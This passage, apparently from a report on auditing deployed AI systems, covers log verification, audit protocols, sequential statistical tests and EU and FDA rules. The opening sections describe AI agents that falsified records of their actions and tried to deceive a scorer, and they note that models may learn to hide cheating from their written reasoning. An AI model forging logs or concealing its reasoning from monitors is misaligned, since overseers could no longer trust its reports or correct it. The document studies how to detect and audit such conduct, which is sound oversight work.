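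That seems too harsh. The investigators read many messages and passages themselves, and their tracing test exposed a large gap in what OpenAI had given them. DeBardeleben notes that there was also evidence from outside OpenAI, because Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. An agent that controls its own transcript may not control the logs of the company it attacks, so comparing the two is a good way to catch forgeries. The lowest score is more useful for deciding what to fix first. Here, that would mean having a different company's model read the transcripts.

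Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a typical internal audit, with a staff team, a second agent and the provider's logs, would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This figure comes from a model, not from real audits. The model assumes that 90% of the second agent's misses come from causes it shares with the first agent, and that the staff report a fault 60% of the time.

They also warn that a record can be authentic and still incomplete. They cite a survey of web addresses in which 74 readings had stopped at exactly the software's size limit. A signature on such a reading proves that nobody changed it, but not that it covers the whole page. They therefore want every important record to state whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from, and what it left out.

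### Cost, privacy and stated reasons

Recording agents' actions adds little delay, but reading the records can be expensive. Nian and colleagues found that checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. METR's analysis used credits worth about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that rate, reading the transcripts of 20,000 agents would cost about $6 million.

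A quick first search can reduce the number of transcripts that need closer review. Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but a search that catches only about half of such incidents could also have found all four. Claude was also reviewing the work of other Claude models, a weakness that substrate independence measures.

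Full logs create a privacy problem even when no customer is involved. The agents copied private Hugging Face records onto their message board, so anyone who keeps the board as evidence also keeps those records. In ordinary use, an agent's log may contain its user's emails, medical questions and passwords. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a limit on how operators collect, keep and redact evidence.

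One compromise is to keep the structure of every action for a long time and its content for a short time. The permanent log might record that an agent emailed someone outside the company at 10:05 with a named person's approval. The email's text would be encrypted so that only people investigating a reported incident could read it. The operator would have to choose the permanent fields with its rules in mind, because deleting a field can make it impossible to prove that a rule was broken.

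An agent's written reasoning is the most revealing part of the log and the hardest to verify. Without it, METR could not have learned that the agents were trying to deceive a scorer that did not exist. The agents falsified records of their actions, but METR found no sign that they altered their reasoning to fool the scorer. Still, an agent's stated reason may not be why it acted, and much of the text was too terse to understand out of context.

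Training can also make a model's stated reasoning less honest. One LessWrong commenter argues that if developers penalise a model for writing about cheating while still rewarding it for completing the task, the best strategy is to cheat without writing about it. OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning. An auditor can't tell from a transcript whether a developer has trained on a model's reasoning, so the developer needs to record it.

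## What a standard audit protocol would have to specify

During a short investigation, METR had to invent a way to find gaps in OpenAI's logs. Auditors working under the EU's Digital Services Act had more time, but they tested the same duties in different ways and reached verdicts that are hard to compare. A standard protocol would settle the main choices before an audit starts.

### What practitioners say is missing

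*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4) is a survey published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in spring 2025 with more than 200 people from government, companies, universities and civil society. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements into six categories of monitoring. The examples in the table are for an invented chatbot that tutors pupils in maths.

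| Category | Question | Example for the tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still work as intended? | Are its solutions still correct after an update? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Does it slow down on Sunday evenings? |
| Human factors | How do people and the system interact? | Do pupils try fewer problems themselves after a month? |
| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | Can a pupil trick it into revealing another pupil's work? |
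| Compliance | Does it follow laws and policies? | Does it store children's data lawfully? |
| Large-scale impacts | What does it do to society? | Do schools that use it teach maths better or worse? |

Participants repeatedly asked for trusted standards, and one said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Human factors, the category that covers most interaction effects, had the widest range of unsolved problems. It also took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the literature. Rao and colleagues read this as a sign that researchers have neglected it.

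The survey records opinions and does not test any monitoring method, so it is better evidence of demand for a standard than of what the standard should contain. It ends with open questions about who should monitor what, when, why and how. A protocol with nine items would settle most of these questions for a particular system.

### The claim, the version and the users

An auditor has to start with a *claim* that evidence could contradict. "The tutor is good for learning" is too vague to test, but an auditor could test "In at most 5% of sessions, the tutor gives a full solution before the pupil has tried the problem." Without an exact claim, two correct audits can seem to disagree. For example, Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers depends on whether the auditor counts injury crashes or all crashes reported to the police.

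The *version* covers everything that affects behaviour, including the model, its standing instructions, its memory settings and the app around it. GPT-4o behaved differently through the API and in the ChatGPT app, so a score for "GPT-4o" means little unless the auditor names the interface. The version entry also needs dates, since an operator may change the system during the audit, as Meta did with Facebook's feed.

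The protocol must also specify the population and length of interactions. Suppose a chatbot has a 2% chance of flattering the user in each reply. It will do so at least once in 10% of five-reply conversations and in 64% of fifty-reply ones. Two auditors who chose these lengths could report these figures for the same chatbot, and a reader might conclude that one had tested a much worse product.

### The measure, the comparison and the evidence

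A *measure over sequences* scores a whole history of use instead of a single output. For the tutor, it could be the share of problems that a pupil attempts before asking for help, recorded every week. Workshop participants warned of the "streetlight effect", the habit of measuring whatever is easiest to see. Thumbs-up clicks, for example, are easy to count, but OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows that they can reveal very little.

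The auditor also has to say how to average the scores. Suppose a tenth of the pupils account for half of all sessions, and the tutor gives away the solution in half of those pupils' sessions but never does so with anyone else. The rate is 25% if every session counts equally and 5% if every pupil does. A company that can choose the averaging method after seeing the data will presumably report the lower rate.

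The protocol would also have to specify a *comparison*, such as an earlier version, a human tutor or a group without the product. Most pupils get better at maths over a school year, so a rise in their marks is not evidence that the product works. The TikTok audits used control accounts for the same reason.

The *access* entry records what evidence the auditor had and who selected it. A company may hand over only part of its logs, as OpenAI at first did with METR. The entry also records a grade for the auditor's independence and whether anyone has checked the simulated users against real ones.

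### When to repeat the audit, and what follows from it

A protocol's *cadence* needs to include both scheduled tests and tests triggered by updates. Scheduled tests catch slow changes that people would otherwise miss, and update-triggered tests cover a new release that arrives the day after a scheduled test. If one company tests monthly and another tests only before launch, the second will find fewer faults even if their products are equally faulty.

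The *threshold for action* is the result that obliges the operator to act, and the protocol should name the person who must act. Participants complained that organisations often have no plan for handling anomalies. The operator must set the threshold before seeing the results, or it can always call a bad result acceptable. The threshold should also be public. OpenAI has not published one for blocking a launch.

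*Publication* should cover failed tests as well as passed ones, along with the code, sample sizes and changelog. Missing code and data made the earlier TikTok audits hard to repeat. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a company can train its system on published test questions. An auditor could publish the measure and the results immediately, and the questions only after retiring them.

### Why twelve tests produce false alarms

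Repeating a test creates a statistical problem. A conventional test accepts a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong. If an auditor runs twelve independent monthly tests on a system that keeps its promise, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^12 = 0.46

or 46%. Testing all the data so far, instead of only the latest month's, lowers this to roughly 20% after twelve tests, but the figure keeps rising for as long as the tests continue.

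The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. This works only if the auditor knows that number in advance, and an auditor watching a live system usually doesn't. *Anytime-valid* tests avoid this problem by keeping the total chance of a false alarm below 5% however often the auditor looks and whenever the auditor stops.

For a promise about a rate, the auditor can keep a running score S that starts at 1. After each randomly chosen session, the new score is

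S × q/p if the session was bad, or S × (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it was not

Here p is the promised limit and q is a higher rate that the auditor wants to detect. The auditor raises an alarm if S ever reaches 20.

The rule works because S behaves like the money of a gambler who makes only fair bets. If the true rate is p, the average multiplier is p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = 1, so S does not grow on average. A gambler who starts with €1 and makes fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching €20, since a higher chance would make the average holding more than €1. If the true rate is below p, the bets are unfavourable and a false alarm is even less likely.

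The tutor's promised limit is 5%. Suppose the auditor wants to detect a rate of 10%. Each bad session then doubles the score, and each good one multiplies it by 0.947. The auditor examines 50 sessions a month.

| Month | Bad sessions out of 50 | Score at the end of the month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 7.9 |
| 3 | 5 | 22.2 |

The alarm comes in the third month. An ordinary monthly test with a threshold of six bad sessions would have raised it in the second, but it would also raise at least one false alarm within a year in 37% of cases where the tutor's rate was exactly 5%. The anytime-valid test is slower because it protects against such false alarms.

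A protocol would also have to deal with this score's weakness at detecting smaller breaches. If the tutor's true rate were 7%, it would exceed the promised limit, but the score would tend to fall because q is set to 10%. The auditor can keep a second score with q set to 7% and use the average of the two. The average has the same guarantee, but it might need about 1,000 sessions to detect the smaller breach.

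A long good record can also hide a new fault. After 300 sessions with only nine bad ones, the score is about 0.00007. If an update then raised the rate of bad sessions to 10%, the auditor would need about 600 more sessions to detect the change, but only about 150 if the score had been restarted. The auditor should therefore restart the score with every version. Each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, so with four versions a year, the threshold has to rise from 20 to 80 to keep the chance of a false alarm during the year below 5%.

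The guarantee also depends on how the auditor samples sessions. If one pupil supplies ten of the sessions, a single bad habit counts ten times, so the auditor should draw at most one session per pupil.

### Limits that an auditor can monitor

The running score is an example of a general approach to auditing that Vadlamani and colleagues propose, in which the auditor monitors *constraint violations* under uncertainty. A constraint is a limit on something measurable, such as the tutor's 5%. The auditor keeps estimating the risk that the system has broken the limit, and someone steps in when that risk becomes too high. For systems that keep changing, this works better than a yearly pass or fail.

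Limits to monitor are hard to find. Fairness has a few, but safety has hardly any. One fairness limit is the American four-fifths rule, under which a hiring test is suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that many researchers assume they know unsafe behaviour when they see it, and suggest that limits may have to be written separately for each field.

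An auditor should withhold some of the measures and test cases from the developer. Otherwise the developer could train the model on the audit's own measure until it passes, much as OpenAI trained on thumbs-up clicks. For the same reason, an audit should not count as a success just because its findings shaped an update that then passed.

### Testing where the logs are thin

Logs from an old version can say little about situations that only the new version often creates. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, call these situations *audit blind spots* and show how to spend a limited number of extra tests, or probes, on them. In simplified form, they measure how badly the auditor's data match the new version's use by

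mismatch = sum over situations s of d(s)² / c(s)

where d(s) is the share of the new version's use that falls in situation s, and c(s) is that situation's share of the auditor's data. A perfect match gives 1. A bound on the squared error of the auditor's estimate is proportional to the mismatch divided by the number of sessions.

Suppose 2% of the old tutor's sessions ran past 50 messages, but 20% of the new tutor's will because it asks more follow-up questions. With logs alone, the mismatch is 0.8²/0.98 + 0.2²/0.02 = 2.65. If the auditor has 900 logged sessions and adds 100 long probes, long sessions make up 11.8% of the data and the mismatch falls to 1.06. Without probes, the auditor would need about 2,500 logged sessions for an equally good bound. If the old tutor never had long sessions, no number of its logs would be enough without probes.

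A probe has to go through the earlier steps of an interaction to reach a later one. For example, a simulated pupil has to get through 50 messages before the auditor can see what the tutor does next. Li and colleagues build this restriction into their calculation, and their method revises its plan as results come in. It gave more accurate estimates than the alternatives in two simulated control tasks and in a driving study based on Waymo's public data.

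They did not test the method on conversations, which would be harder because it assumes that what happens next depends only on the current situation and action. In a conversation, the situation would have to include everything said so far, so almost no two would be alike. An auditor could still use the basic idea by sorting sessions into a few types and sending more probes to the types that the logs barely cover.

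### One grade would hide too much

*Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) gives a good reason for a protocol not to rate a system's auditability with a single mark. Liu trained eight policies separately on each of two small control tasks, turned their behaviour into simple rules, and tested six properties, including whether the log matched what the policy had done, how much of the policy's behaviour the rules covered, and whether different policies acted alike.

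Passing one test did not predict passing another. The policies' rule sets had an average similarity of 0.56, measured in the same way as the similarity of TikTok hashtags, but in new situations the policies chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, no better than chance. An auditor who compared only the rules would have greatly overestimated how alike the policies were.

The tasks are far simpler than tutoring, so we can't draw conclusions about chatbots from the numbers, but the distinction still applies to them. Even a perfect, tamper-proof log shows only what the tutor said, which may have been bad teaching. Auditors should therefore publish a separate result for each property they test.

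### What existing rules already require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to monitor. The duty applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, which include some AI used in hiring, education and medical devices. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, these providers must collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's lifetime, under a written plan. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

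The Act originally required the European Commission to adopt a harmonised template for this plan. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The stated benefit is that providers can fit the monitoring to their own organisation, but two companies with similar products can monitor different things and both comply.

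The Omnibus also postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It is less clear when Article 72 applies, because it is in a different chapter from the postponed rules. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists the article as applying to AI in some regulated products since 2 August 2026. But the monitoring is meant to check compliance with requirements that do not yet apply, so providers may have little to check until they do.

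The law contains one update trigger. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply need not meet them until its design changes significantly. Because the trigger is a change by the provider, it would not apply if users slowly became dependent on a system whose design stayed the same.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more detailed rules for updates to medical AI. A manufacturer that applies to sell a device can include a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan lists the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one, the results required, and an assessment of the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, the maker of a program that looks for tumours in scans could plan to retrain it for new scanners and promise to release a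 new version only if it still finds 95% of tumours.

| Protocol item | Article 72 | FDA change control plan |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The system still meets the Act's requirements | The changed device is still safe and effective |
| Measure | Left to the provider | Proposed by the manufacturer, reviewed by the FDA |
| Cadence and triggers | Throughout the system's lifetime, with no set interval | Before the release of each planned change |
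| Threshold for action | None in the article | Set in the plan before the change |

The FDA's approach is better at making a company commit to a plan in advance, and a regulator reads the plan before it takes effect. But the plan focuses on changes to the device. If doctors came to trust the program so much that they stopped looking closely at scans themselves, the program would still find 95% of tumours and the plan would not require a new test.

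### What standards bodies have produced

Technical standards could supply the details Article 72 leaves out. A company that follows a *harmonised standard*, meaning one the EU has officially listed, is presumed to comply with the part of the AI Act that the standard covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one such standard was ready.

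That standard, EN 18286, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It sets requirements for how a provider manages quality. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI and lets the organisation decide what to monitor, how and when. An auditor can certify that a company follows such a system without judging whether the company's measures would reveal harm to users. Audits under ISAE 3000, the accounting standard used for social media platforms, had much the same weakness.

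ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology, has published the closest match to a protocol for changing systems. Its *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) specifies audits that continue while a system is in use. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* explains that the specification relies on recurring measurements and automatically collected evidence, and treats change as normal. ETSI says it also covers how to turn legal requirements into criteria an auditor can assess. However, it is not a harmonised standard, so a company that adopts it gets no presumption of compliance.

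Software can collect response times and error rates automatically every minute, but someone has to test pupils to find out whether they have learned any maths.

### One protocol or one for each sector?

Rao and colleagues report strong arguments for and against common standards. Participants wanted them partly for practical reasons. One complained that metrics are calculated differently for every use case, which makes it hard to build shared monitoring tools. Incident databases also each have their own criteria, so their counts cannot simply be added together.

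However, the right measures depend on what the system is used for. Crashes per million miles have no equivalent in tutoring, and the right length of interaction to audit might be one journey for a taxi and a school year for a tutor. Rao and colleagues also cite a warning that standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. A detailed protocol for every kind of AI would probably be out of date before standards bodies agreed on it.

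European law is moving toward both general and sector-specific rules. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the new quality standard as not specific to any sector. The Digital Omnibus, however, moved AI in machinery largely under the machinery rules, and Article 72 of the AI Act lets makers of some regulated products add AI monitoring to their existing plans.

Sector rules work well for a product with one purpose but badly for a general chatbot, which may be a tutor in the afternoon and a companion at night. If education and health regulators each audited only their own part, neither might notice that the same pupils were using the chatbot for six hours a day.

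It would probably be best for all audits to use a common list of items, with each sector setting the contents. Every audit would have to state its claim, the version tested, the length of interaction and so on, and a body that knows the field would set minimum values, such as a full term for a tutor. These minimums are essential because without them auditors could fill in the form by copying the wording of the law, as EY did for Facebook.

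### The protocol applied to the tutor

Suppose the maths tutor's developer trains new versions partly on pupils' ratings, and pupils in a hurry prefer full solutions to hints. Each solution is correct, so a test of single replies finds nothing wrong. But if a pupil starts by attempting 80% of problems before asking for help, and this share falls by a tenth of its value each week, it will be 28% after ten weeks.

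| Item | Entry for the tutor |
|---|---|
| Claims | It gives a full solution before the pupil has tried in at most 5% of sessions. After a term, its users do no more than 0.1 standard deviations worse than other pupils on a test taken without it |
| Version | The model, instructions, memory settings and app released on 1 September |
| Population and length | Pupils aged 13 to 15, over a 12-week term |
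| Measure over sequences | The share of problems each pupil attempts before asking for help, week by week |
| Comparison | Classes chosen at random to get the tutor a term later |
| Access | The auditor draws sessions from the complete logs, and the schools run the test |
| Cadence and triggers | 200 sessions a month and a test every term, plus a new check after any update or if average use rises by 20% |
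| Threshold for action | If the running score reaches 80, the developer restores the previous version within two days |
| Publication | Every result, the code and the changelog, but no pupil's conversations |

The monthly check requires few resources. At 200 sessions a month, it would usually detect a rate of 10% in a little over a month, even with the higher threshold that allows for four versions a year. The trigger based on average use would detect a change in the pupils without an update, which the trigger in the AI Act would miss.

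The test of learning needs many more pupils. If pupils' results were independent, each group would need about 1,240 pupils for an 80% chance of confirming the claim when the tutor makes no difference. But pupils in the same class share a teacher and tend to get similar results. If results within classes of 25 have a correlation of 0.1, each group needs about 4,200 pupils, or 170 classes. Every school would have to contribute about two classes, and half of these would wait a term for the tutor. A developer with only ten schools could not run this test alone, which is a reason for an education authority to organise a joint trial of several tutors.

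It is unclear whether European law would require any of this. The law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), points out that the Act does not class every AI system in education as high-risk. The high-risk category includes systems that schools use to evaluate what pupils have learned, even if only to decide what they should study next. It would probably cover a tutor that marks pupils' work and chooses their next exercise, but probably not one that only answers questions about homework, although pupils could become just as dependent on it.
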